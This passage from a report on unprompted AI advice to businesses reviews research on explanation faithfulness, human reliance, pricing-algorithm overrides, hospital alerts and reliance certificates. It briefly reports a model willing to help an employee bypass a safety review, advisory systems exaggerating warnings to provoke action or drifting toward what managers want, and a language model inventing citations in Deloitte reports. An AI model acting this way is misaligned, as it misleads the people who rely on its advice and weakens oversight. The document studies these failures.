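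*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the test a firm would want. An AI agent looked for odd behaviour in models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 runs, gave the wrong range for the random numbers the code produced. The names of two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 runs.

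In another case, a model was willing to help an employee get around a safety review, and they traced this to a standing instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". Firms write such instructions too. If someone at the pump maker had told the system to be decisive, that might be why it recommended 40 percent, and the manager probably wouldn't find that instruction among the reasons in the message.

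A full investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues one or two dollars. Rerunning an agent over months of company records would cost more, but probably far less than moving 40 percent of an order.

All these experiments start from a prompt, so they mainly test why a model gave a certain answer. To test why the system chose Corvane, and why it did so on Monday, the pump maker would also have to rerun the monitoring with the correct dates and see whether any message about Corvane appears.

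### Asking the system what would change its advice

The manager could also ask the system, "What would have to be different for you to recommend staying with Corvane?" The answer is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the facts would have changed the advice. It is useful because the firm can check it. If the system says it would recommend staying with Corvane with a delivery gap under three days, somebody can set the gap to two days in a copy of the records and see what the system recommends.

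The check has to take place in a new session because a model that can see its original answer may be biased by it, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, applies the same kind of check to chains of thought. It changes the factors described as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the model behaves as the reasoning implied.

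Larger models seem to be better at identifying what would change their decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that the changes they proposed more often had that effect. Prompts that guided the models with a rationale made the proposed changes smaller and closer to the evidence people would have pointed to, but less faithful. A vendor that adjusts its prompts until managers like the explanations could therefore make them less faithful without noticing.

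Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. After training on thousands of such questions with known answers, the models got much better at answering them, including for types of prompt that the training hadn't covered. Training models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. These explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the model would do, but their specific, confident claims were often wrong and misled strong readers.

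A test of two small models found no sign that a model has better access to its own reasons than an outsider does. A different model, trained on the same data about the first model's behaviour, predicted that behaviour equally well. Earlier studies disagree about this, and larger models may differ. For now, the manager has little reason to prefer the system's account of itself to that of another capable model that has read the same records.

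Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools made the agent better at predicting the effect of an edit than it was when it only read the conversation. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

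Explanations often include links to sources, such as an invoice or an email. The manager can open the link and see that the source exists, but the source may not support the claim.

In the Corvane message, the email asking for payment within 30 days is real, and it shows that Corvane asked for earlier payment. It doesn't show that Corvane is short of cash, because the foundry asked all its customers for the same terms. The delivery log is also real, but it shows when staff recorded deliveries, which may not be when the trucks arrived. A source can also be out of date. The agents in AutoBuddy, Microsoft's simulated office, almost always cited real records, yet they often reopened requests that somebody had already answered. The messages they cited showed that a colleague had made the request, but not whether it was still open.

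Counting working links overstates how well a system supports its advice. Suppose a message makes ten claims and eight have working links, but only six of the linked documents support the claims next to them. Then 75 percent of the citations are sound, and 60 percent of the claims have support. A firm needs both figures, because a system could improve the first by linking only its safest claims. Someone also has to decide in advance whether a phrase like "short of cash" counts as one claim or as an inference from several.

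The system may also have found the source after it reached the conclusion. *Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026), a discussion paper without data, gives an invented example. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it answers that he had mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He did mention both, but he can't tell whether they shaped the recommendation or whether the assistant looked back through the conversation afterwards for something that fitted.

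The pump maker can test for this by removing the payment request and running the system again. If the system still recommends moving 40 percent but links to the testy email from March instead, the payment request didn't lead to the advice.

A source that the system attached after producing its advice can still be good evidence. If Corvane's bank had written that it was withdrawing the foundry's credit, the letter should matter to the manager's decision about Corvane no matter when the system found it. But it wouldn't tell her much about whether to believe the system's next message, because the system didn't rely on the letter to produce this one.

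### What explanations do to their readers

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people follow good advice and reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations do this with 240 people who judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Everyone saw photographs, technical details and a recommendation from an AI that was right for 75 percent of the cars. Half also saw the AI's reasons.

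| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the AI when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept right advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. The small drop in the bottom row could be due to chance. The overall share of correct decisions rose by about 3 percentage points, to 65 percent, but people would have reached 75 percent by always following the AI.

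This gain depended on the AI usually being right. People followed right advice 4.7 points more often with explanations and wrong advice 2.3 points more often. If they reacted in the same way to the scan for supplier problems, whose flags were right 15.4 percent of the time, the share of correct decisions would change by

0.154 × 4.7 − 0.846 × 2.3 = −1.2 points

If the 2.3 points were really zero, the result would be a gain of 0.7 points instead. So an explanation that helps people use a good system may have no effect, or do some harm, when the system raises many false alarms.

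Mishra and colleagues also showed some people what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. This was more clearly harmful. People followed right advice 4.9 points more often but wrong advice 6.1 points more often, which at the scan's precision would lower the share of correct decisions by 4.4 points. The effect came from cars on which the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. When the assessments disagreed, people behaved as if they hadn't seen them. A Corvane message that lists "delivery data: at risk" and "payment data: at risk" could persuade the manager in the same way.

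Explanations can help people catch errors when the error is visible in the explanation. In earlier research that Mishra and colleagues cite, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Other studies they cite suggest that reliance depends less on whether there is an explanation than on whether people can check the claim themselves. For example, "Corvane's last six deliveries were late" can easily be checked with a call to the loading dock, while "Corvane's overall risk profile has deteriorated" is harder to check.

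In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked at which errors people notice. They showed each of 800 people one AI judgement, with the AI's reasoning, about whether something in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, they had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

| Reasoning | Readers who said it contained an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
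|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

People missed most of the omissions, and omissions were also the most common error when the researchers examined reasoning from six AI models. The Corvane message has this kind of flaw. It leaves out the warehouse's memo, though it contains no false statement about the records and doesn't contradict itself. The researchers asked everyone in the experiment whether the reasoning contained an error. A busy manager might notice even less, since nobody asks her to look for one.

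Having another AI check the reasoning has the same weakness. When Park and colleagues asked AI checkers a general question about errors, the checkers caught 31 percent of the omissions. With a list of error types, they caught 79 percent but also objected to 20 percent of the sound explanations. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they caught 90 percent but objected to half of the sound explanations.

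A confident tone also made people less likely to report an error. They reported one 50.4 percent of the time when the reasoning used words like "might" and 40.5 percent of the time when it used words like "clearly". These averages seem to include sound explanations, so some of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms, though the drop was largest for omissions. The tone hardly affected people's agreement with the AI or their trust in it.

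The same experiment is this report's main source for the idea that people check the reasons for a conclusion less carefully when they agree with it. People who agreed more with the AI's judgement reported fewer errors (correlation −0.29). Among those who read flawed reasoning, the ones who missed the error rated their agreement at 4.08 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.30 for those who found it. These results could mean that agreement makes people careless, but they fit equally well if finding an error makes people disagree. The order of the questions favours the second explanation, because people had to look for an error before they rated their agreement. The researchers write that their findings don't show that agreement reduces attention. Even so, a purchasing manager who has never liked Corvane should probably check the message's reasoning with extra care.

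Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of personal and moral advice, but didn't measure scrutiny themselves. They used a questionnaire to find which values mattered most to each of 121 people, and asked them which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. In 40 percent of choices, people picked the adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. In 31 percent, they picked the one that shared both their values and the favoured decision, and in 29 percent, the one that shared only the decision.

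So people don't simply want an adviser that agrees with them, which is encouraging for unprompted warnings. But the participants were choosing whom to ask, and they were less willing to let an AI act for them. In a later part of the study, they refused all three advisers 12 percent of the time when the AI would only give advice and 38 percent of the time when it would act on their behalf.

For every dilemma the researchers built, GPT-5.5 wrote a case for each option from each value, so the same value could support either choice. Caring about your friend can be a reason to go to her party, but it can also be a reason to stay home so that you don't overextend yourself and strain the friendship. Similarly, protecting production is a reason to leave a shaky foundry and a reason not to switch foundries in the middle of a quarter. If the manager likes the message because it is about protecting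 production, she has learned very little about whether to move the orders.

### Working out the advice before writing it

If a language model's account of its own advice is unreliable, a firm can work out the advice with a separate calculation and use the model only to put the result into words. People can then inspect the calculation to see the reasons for the advice.

Suppose the pump maker has a statistical model that estimates the probability p that Corvane fails to deliver next quarter. If Corvane does fail, every 20 percent of orders already moved to Tarn saves £200,000 in lost production. Tarn charges £25,000 extra to take 20 percent at short notice and £70,000 to take 40 percent. The expected gains, compared with doing nothing, are

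move 20 percent: £200,000 × p − £25,000

move 40 percent: £400,000 × p − £70,000

With p at 30 percent, moving 20 percent gains £35,000 and moving 40 percent gains £50,000, so the system recommends 40 percent. It can also report that it would recommend moving 20 percent if p were below 22.5 percent, and staying with Corvane if p were below 12.5 percent. If somebody corrects the delivery dates and p drops to 5 percent, both moves lose money and the system drops the recommendation. These calculations explain why the system gave this advice and rejected the alternatives, so nobody has to ask a language model to guess. The rule that raised the alert, with its date and limit, explains the subject and timing of the advice.

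The Bank of Montreal (BMO) describes a system with a similar structure. One layer predicts outcomes, such as a 78 percent chance that a client will leave the bank within four to six months. A causal layer estimates which actions would change that outcome. It might estimate that a call from a relationship manager keeps certain clients from leaving, while a general promotional offer has almost no effect. An agent layer built on language models then generates an explanation of why the client is at risk, the evidence, which action should help most and how confident the bank is. BMO says it grounds recommendations in the outputs of the other layers, the bank's policies and approved data because language models can introduce reasoning that is hard to validate.

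Separating the prediction from the action improves on a bare risk score, because nobody can tell from the 78 percent alone whether a phone call would help. But BMO's agent does more than word the recommendation. It combines the predictions with policies, past outcomes and other context to suggest what the bank should do next, so the language model may still produce part of the recommendation, and the problems described above would apply to that part. BMO's account also contains no test results, so it shows how a bank thinks about the problem but not how well the solution works.

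The prediction may also be hard to inspect. BMO notes that its most accurate models are often the hardest to interpret, because they combine thousands of pieces of data in complicated ways. It explains their predictions with methods such as SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. A high share for "fewer logins" means that the drop in logins raised the model's estimate that the client will leave, but it doesn't show that the drop would be why the client leaves. Mishra and colleagues also cite research in which methods of this kind gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

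The causal layer is the hardest to get right. If relationship managers tend to call the clients they get on with, those clients may stay because of the relationship, and the calls will look more effective than they are. Statistical methods can correct for this only if the bank has recorded why the managers chose those clients. A bank can also call a random selection of clients and compare them with those it didn't call. The pump maker can hardly move orders away from randomly chosen foundries, and it has too few foundries to learn much if it did. Its £200,000 and its 30 percent would be rougher guesses than BMO's figures, although they would look just as precise in the message.

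The pump maker would also lose some of the appeal of a proactive agent. The calculation compares only the options that somebody entered, so it can't turn up a new one, such as asking the warehouse about inspection dates. It also can't use the email from March or the memo unless somebody turns them into data. A language model that reads everything might find the email or the memo, though in the Corvane case it didn't. One compromise is to let the language model search freely and raise questions, but require a recorded calculation before it recommends moving any money.

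This design does not catch wrong data. With the inspection dates in the records, the pump maker's system would calculate correctly and explain its reasoning faithfully, but it would still be wrong about Corvane. A faithful explanation at least gives the manager a chance to see why, because it points her to the delivery dates instead of the payment request.

The language model can still introduce errors when it writes the final message. A program can check every number in the message against the calculation and reject the message if any differ. Changes in wording are harder to catch. If the model shortens the calculation's "recorded delivery dates" to "delivery dates", every number will still match, but the manager loses the one word that might have made her think of the warehouse.

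## Field studies and reported failures in organisations

For years, hotels and retailers have used software that recommends prices unprompted and lets staff overrule it. Their records show what people do with such advice when their own sales depend on it.

These systems predate language-model agents. They use statistics to make one kind of recommendation about a fixed list of products, so people chose the question in advance. Researchers can use the records to tell whether a firm gains when staff override unrequested advice, but not how well a system chooses what to advise on. Good field data on newer agents are much harder to find. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner published the hotel study below in a journal in January 2026, but they were already presenting it in 2021. Microsoft's figures for Farmlands are recent but cover only hours saved.

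### Hotel managers who rarely changed a price

In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine hotels of about 50 rooms each, eight of them at resorts. An outside company's algorithm tracks bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices, and recommends a price for every type of room on every arrival date. The manager sees the recommendations when she logs in. She can accept them with one click, but to set a different price she has to open another screen and type it in.

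Over about 14 months, the recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week, while managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. When they changed a price that had matched the system's previous recommendation, they exactly copied the new one 84 percent of the time. Across all the data, the figure was about two thirds. The 84 percent overstates how much of the advice managers followed, because they left most of it unread or did nothing about it.

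Managers copied the recommended price more often when it proposed a big change, which is when one might expect them to check more carefully. They copied it 95 percent of the time when it had moved by more than 10 percent. Garcia and colleagues think that busy managers ignore small changes, and that when a large one gets their attention, they click "accept" because they are still too busy to work out a price themselves.

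The researchers built a model to estimate what this costs. In the model, profit falls with the square of the pricing error, so a 10 percent error loses four times as much profit as a 5 percent error. The best price depends on three pieces of information. The algorithm has the first. The manager thinks of the second, such as the hotel's chef being on leave, as soon as she pays attention, but she gets the third only by thinking hard.

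According to the model, the managers at every hotel had most of the useful information but rarely used it. If nobody had ever changed a price, the hotels would have lost money from wrong prices. The managers' pricing removed only 1 to 3 percent of those losses. Letting the algorithm set all prices would have removed from 4 percent at one hotel to as much as 36 percent at another. About 80 percent of the improvement would have come from changing prices more often.

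No hotel in the study tried this, so the gains are only estimates. They also depend on how fast the right answer changes. A room price can go out of date within a week, and somebody can correct it the next day. The pump maker chooses its foundries a few times a year and could not easily undo a mistake, so it has much less to gain from acting without its purchasing manager.

### Advice that exaggerates to get a reaction

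The hotels pay the software company a fixed fee, but the company advertises how much its customers' revenue has grown. It therefore wants managers to update their prices more often than they find worthwhile. It can encourage this by exaggerating the price changes it recommends. If the data point to a 10 percent increase, managers are more likely to respond to a recommendation of 12 percent.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations overstated the change in the best price by a factor of about 1.2 on average. In their summary, they put the factor at individual hotels between 1.05 and 1.5. If the pump maker's system exaggerated by a factor of 1.2, it would recommend moving 40 percent of the orders when the best estimate was 33 percent.

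The evidence for this is indirect because the researchers had no access to the algorithm. When managers typed in their own prices, they changed them by only 0.72 percent on average for every 1 percent in the recommendation. This is partly because managers mostly set a price by hand when they know something that points the other way. In the model, the rest of the gap comes from managers correcting for exaggeration. But managers who were just cautious about large changes might behave similarly, and the model assumes that managers judge the exaggeration correctly.

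Even if the estimate is right, the exaggeration did much less damage than the delays. In the model, an algorithm that set every price and kept exaggerating would still bring most of the gains. But if developers reward a system that only advises for getting managers to act, it can learn to exaggerate its warnings. Managers who notice will discount everything it sends, including the warnings that aren't exaggerated.

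A system can also drift the other way, towards what managers already want to do. The fashion retailer Zara shows how that could happen.

### Zara's managers and their old rule

Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks, and a manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut. Caro and Gallien (2011) worked with the company to build a system that forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue. In a controlled trial in all Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6 percent.

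Zara then introduced the system in other countries and left the final decision to the managers. Their pay depended on revenue, so the company expected them to follow the recommendations, but many didn't. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) looked at the winter sale of 2010 in 56 countries. Where Zara owned the stores, managers overrode 39 percent of the recommendations. In franchise countries, where another firm ran the stores and had complete freedom over prices, they overrode 54 percent.

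Most of these overrides were price cuts. The median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the median decision was to cut it by 20 percent.

Before the system arrived, managers divided their remaining stock by weekly sales and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. Suppose a country has 600 sweaters left at €20, sells 100 a week and has four weeks to go. The sweaters would last six weeks, so managers following this rule would cut the price. If a price of €12 would sell all 600, the stores would take in €7,200. At €20 they would sell only 400 but take in €8,000, which is €800 more.

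The records fit this explanation. For each extra week the stock would last, managers were about one percentage point more likely to override the system, and they moved further from its price when they did. Having more prices to set made managers of Zara's own stores more likely to override, but franchise managers slightly less likely. So a heavier workload doesn't always lead people to defer to a system.

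Zara tried to influence the managers by changing what the screen displayed. In summer 2011 it added a score showing sale revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. This had no clear effect. A year later, it added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year, and the rate at which franchise managers followed the system rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. The score probably meant little to managers until they could compare it with something.

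Everybody got the new screen at the same time, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Managers of the company's own stores had helped improve the system, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. The rate rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the system least and fell by 5 points among those who had followed it most. Some of this change would probably have happened anyway, because people with unusually low or high figures in one year tend to be closer to the average in the next.

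Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca treat overrides mainly as lost revenue. The 2008 trial gives them good reason to, but it compared the whole new process with the old one and didn't measure whether a particular override lost money. Revenue improved as managers followed the system more, though the published charts omit the amounts for confidentiality and other things may have changed between 2010 and 2013.

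If Zara had trained its system to recommend whatever managers would accept, the system would have learned to suggest early price cuts. Managers would have accepted its recommendations more often, but the company would have lost the system's benefit.

### Which overrides were worth making

To find out whether overrides help, a firm has to block some of them at random and compare the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two such experiments at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked.

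At Zalando, unlike at the hotels or Zara, the algorithm sets prices by default. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only to lower a price. They did this for about 7 percent of prices. Pricing managers then approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits the country, so nobody reviews the individual prices.

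Before the first experiment, Zalando's software compared the profit margin it expected at each manager's price with the margin it expected at its own price. The company took the half of the overrides that looked worst by this measure, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of them for 15 days without the category managers' knowledge. Blocking raised prices by 30 percent and reduced revenue by 60 percent, but increased profit by 237 percent. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because there was little profit without blocking, when half of these products made money and the other half lost it.

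The second experiment ran for 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides whether they looked good or bad. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 percent and profit didn't clearly change overall. But the effect on profit differed greatly depending on which overrides were blocked. Blocking the better-looking half reduced profit, while blocking the worse-looking half seemed to increase it, as in the first experiment, although this time the increase could have been due to chance.

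The algorithm's forecasts only sorted the overrides into groups. The experiments then measured actual profits, which avoided the circularity of judging overrides by the algorithm's own forecasts. The results show that the forecasts were a useful guide to which groups of overrides would be profitable, though they could still be wrong about any single override. Two weeks may be too short to show the full effect, since higher prices leave more stock to sell later.

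Huelden and colleagues think the good overrides came from knowledge of fashion trends that hadn't yet appeared in the sales data. A habit of setting the same discount in every country probably contributed a lot to the bad ones. A discount that clears slow-selling boots in one country loses revenue in another where people were buying them at the higher price.

A retailer of car parts ran a similar experiment, which Kesavan and Kushwaha describe in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*. The retailer's software flagged parts that stores should stop carrying, and merchants could decide to keep them. For about 4,400 flagged parts, the retailer followed the software's recommendations in about 15 percent of its stores, chosen at random, and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

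The overall loss was only just distinguishable from chance in some of the researchers' further checks, but the differences between kinds of product were clearer. Overrides increased profitability for parts whose sales were still growing and reduced it for parts whose sales were steady or declining. A merchant might know that a popular car is reaching the age at which its pumps start to fail, while the software's data show only that few people have bought the pump so far. For an old part, the sales history already contains most of the relevant information, and a merchant who overrides the software may just be reluctant to drop the part.

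*Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis that includes a randomised field experiment, built a model of how salespeople set prices for business customers. The model's consistent pricing led to higher profits in most cases, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

| | What the system does | How often staff depart from it | Effect on the business |
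|---|---|---|---|
| Nine hotels | Suggests room prices | Prices change every 35 days, recommendations every 7 | Full automation would remove an estimated 4–36% of losses from wrong prices |
| Zara, own stores | Suggests price cuts | 39% of recommendations | Not measured for single overrides; the whole process raised revenue by about 6% in a trial |
| Zara, franchises | Suggests price cuts | 54% of recommendations | As above |
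| Zalando | Sets prices | About 7% of prices | No clear effect on profit overall; better-looking overrides raised it |
| Car-parts retailer | Flags parts to drop | The experiment covers only overridden cases | Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% |

Overrides therefore seem most useful when somebody knows a specific fact that the system doesn't have, especially about something new or unusual. They do harm when people fall back on a rule of thumb, such as clearing the shelves or charging everyone the same. In the Corvane case, the foreman has a fact that the system lacks, because he has seen the trucks arrive on time. The manager adds information if she overrides the system because of what he tells her, but probably not if she does it because she has always bought from Corvane.

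Overrides would probably work better for the pump maker than this comparison suggests. The retailers' systems had a clear target and a lot of data on thousands of similar products. A foundry that may be running out of cash is much more like the uncommon product and the unfamiliar client, where people did better than the model.

### What hospitals learned about alerts

Hospitals have a much longer record of unrequested advice. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy, a high dose or another drug the patient takes. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of these warnings.

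Many of those overrides were sensible. Nanji and colleagues examined warnings in outpatient care in 2014 and found that clinicians had overridden about half of them. The researchers judged about half of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. For example, a warning about combining two drugs doesn't help if the patient has taken both safely for years. A high override rate can therefore mean that the warnings are poor, that people are ignoring good ones, or both.

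Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alerts as they pile up, including the ones that matter. Unlike algorithm aversion, it doesn't require any opinion of the system, because dismissing messages can become a habit. In 2017, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians were less likely to accept a reminder when they received more reminders during a patient's visit and when more of those were repeats.

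The earlier calculation for the supplier scan counted only the two hours it takes to check each false flag. If a false flag also makes the manager less likely to open the next true one, it does more harm than the calculation assumed, and the system should wait for stronger evidence before sending an alert. A firm can't detect this effect by judging each message separately.

Sepsis warnings resemble the Corvane message more than drug warnings do, because the software monitors every patient and picks out those who seem to be in danger. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large American maker of hospital software, sold a model that calculated a patient's risk of sepsis from the medical record, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

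Wong and colleagues independently tested the model in 2021 on about 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7 percent of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases (its recall, or sensitivity in medicine), and 12 percent of the stays it flagged involved sepsis (its precision). Out of every 1,000 stays, it would have flagged about 181, of which 22 involved sepsis, and missed 44 sepsis cases.

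The model performed even worse when compared with what doctors already knew. Only 7 percent of all sepsis patients had not received prompt antibiotics and were flagged by the model. This is probably the most important figure for a system that gives unrequested warnings, since a warning about a patient whom doctors are already treating for sepsis adds little except another interruption.

Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Wong and colleagues found 0.63. Different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins may explain part of the gap. A model can score well if it gets credit for flagging patients after doctors have ordered tests or drugs because they already suspect sepsis. The pump maker's system could similarly score well by warning about suppliers that the purchasing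 department had already begun to replace.

Epic revised the model in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. This training should help with differences between hospitals, but a hospital still has to test whether the new version finds patients its doctors would have missed.

A different system, TREWS, has better evidence. Adams and colleagues reported in 2022 on its use in five Johns Hopkins hospitals, where it flagged 6,877 sepsis patients before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest. This shows that clinicians can act on unprompted warnings in a busy hospital. But the study did not randomly assign patients to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts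 faster for patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise, or on wards that gave better care overall, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for these differences.

### Paid reports with invented sources

Most publicly known failures of advice written with language models involve commissioned reports. These failures are evidence of weak checking, but they don't show what happens when an AI system takes the initiative, because people asked for the reports and decided what they should cover.

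In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, for part of the work. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee.

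At least two checks failed. Somebody at Deloitte should have opened each source before the report went out, and the department could have tried a few before accepting it. Neither check requires knowledge of welfare law or AI. Rudge caught the problem because he knew the field and recognised that a colleague hadn't written the book the report attributed to her.

The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's substance or recommendations. If that's true, the recommendations probably weren't based on the sources that were removed. Checking that every source existed would have prevented the embarrassment, but it wouldn't have shown whether the advice followed from the evidence.

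In November 2025, *The Independent*, a news site in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the province contained false citations. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte stood by the recommendations and said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations.

Invented sources are also the easiest kind of failure for an outsider to prove. A reader can search for a book and find that it doesn't exist, but only somebody who knows the warehouse can show that a real delivery log records inspection dates instead of arrival dates. The agents in Microsoft's simulated office almost never invented records but still raised many false alarms, so a firm that checks only for invented sources, as in the Deloitte case, could miss most of what goes wrong with a proactive system.

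### Failures that stay inside the firm

Outsiders could check both Deloitte reports because they were public. A message to a purchasing manager normally has one reader. If it is wrong, she may never find out, and if she does, her company has little reason to tell anyone. We therefore can't estimate from these two public cases how often such errors occur, or whether Deloitte makes more of them than its competitors. There is also no comparison group of reports written without AI, some of which surely contain bad citations too.

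Firms also decide which data researchers see. An anonymous company supplied the hotel data, and the researchers chose hotels with substantial experience of its system. This choice made the data easier to interpret but excluded hotels that had tried the system and abandoned it. Zalando's results are more believable because it published them even though they were mixed, but other retailers may have run similar experiments without publishing the results.

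A failure may go unrecorded even inside the firm. If the pump maker moves 40 percent of its orders and Tarn delivers on time, production continues and nobody has a reason to check how the warehouse logs its deliveries. The records will show that the firm accepted the recommendation and had no shortage that quarter.

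## Checks on a single recommendation

Before Thursday, the purchasing manager can check whether the facts in the message are true, whether the figures follow from the records, and whether the system would give the same advice if somebody worded the question differently. She can't look up whether Corvane will fail next quarter.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) turns that last check into a procedure. Epistemic warrant is the paper's term for the range of circumstances in which a particular recommendation has support. Moving orders away from a late foundry might be justified for almost any manufacturer, only for one with little stock, or not even in the case at hand. Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a reliance certificate, a set of about 30 repeated and varied queries that tests when a model's advice changes.

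### Repeat, reword, narrow, widen

Their version of the certificate works for choices between two options. For Corvane, the question might be: "A manufacturer's main foundry has started delivering late. Is it better to move 40 percent of the orders to a competitor or leave them where they are?" The model answers once, and the certificate tests this first answer. Suppose the answer is "move".

| Step | What changes | Example | Result if the answer reverses |
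|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat (10 queries) | Nothing | The same question again | No Warrant |
| Reword (about 4) | The wording, but not the decision | The options in the opposite order, or "Which is worse?" | No Warrant |
| Narrow (8) | The situation becomes more specific | "A manufacturer with three months of castings in stock" | Conditional Warrant |
| Widen (8) | The situation becomes broader, or a related one | "A company whose main supplier has started delivering late" | Basic Warrant |

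A single reversal is enough to decide the category, which depends on the earliest step where one occurs. A recommendation that passes all four steps without a reversal has Strong Warrant. When the question is "Which is worse?", the model should name the option it did not recommend, so "leave" counts as the same advice.

Suppose the model's answer is "move" in all ten repeats and all the rewordings. In the third step, the answer is "move" seven times, but "leave" for the manufacturer with three months of castings in stock. The recommendation gets Conditional Warrant, whatever happens in the fourth step. The manager now knows to count the housings in the warehouse before doing anything else.

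If the only reversal had come in the fourth step, the result would be Basic Warrant. The advice about the foundry would stand, but she shouldn't apply it to other suppliers without thinking again. If the answer had been "leave" in two of the ten repeats, the result would be No Warrant, and she would need some other reason to move the orders. The advice could still be right, because, as Vardi and Sedoc point out, a model can reasonably switch between two options that are about equally good.

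The rule is strict enough to reject good advice. If a model has a 3 percent chance of giving a stray answer to any query, it has a 35 percent chance of giving at least one in the first 14 queries, and a single stray answer leads to No Warrant. The rule can also be too lenient, because a model that changes its answer 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of getting through ten repeats without a reversal. The certificate therefore records the number of queries and reversals at each step, so that a manager can tell one reversal in 14 queries from seven.

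### How the certificate performed

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on 100 two-option questions about everyday and professional decisions, none of which had an easily verifiable answer. They ran it on seven models and asked 63 people the same questions, and about 21 people answered each one. If advice holds across many circumstances, people who imagine different circumstances should still tend to agree, so human agreement should be higher when warrant is higher.

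They used another 40 questions for which specialists had written or reviewed the expected category in advance. The last column of the table shows how often the certificate matched that category exactly.

| Model | No Warrant (of 100) | Strong Warrant (of 100) | Correlation with human agreement | Exact match (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 36 | 0.411 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 31 | 0.497 | 55% |
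| Llama 3.3 70B | 39 | 32 | 0.585 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43 | 26 | 0.557 | 37.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47 | 27 | 0.520 | 52.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78 | 9 | 0.369 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81 | 15 | 0.145 | not tested |

The correlation is statistically significant for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. The assigned categories depend heavily on the model, so a firm should use a capable one. GPT-4.1 nano assigned No Warrant to 36 of the 40 further questions. It scored 30 percent, barely better than the 25 percent it would have scored by assigning No Warrant to all of them.

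Human agreement is also a weak measure of correctness. People split roughly 14 to 8 on a question about whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, while all seven models got at least Conditional Warrant. The answer is coal, so the split is better evidence that some people were wrong than that the certificate was wrong.

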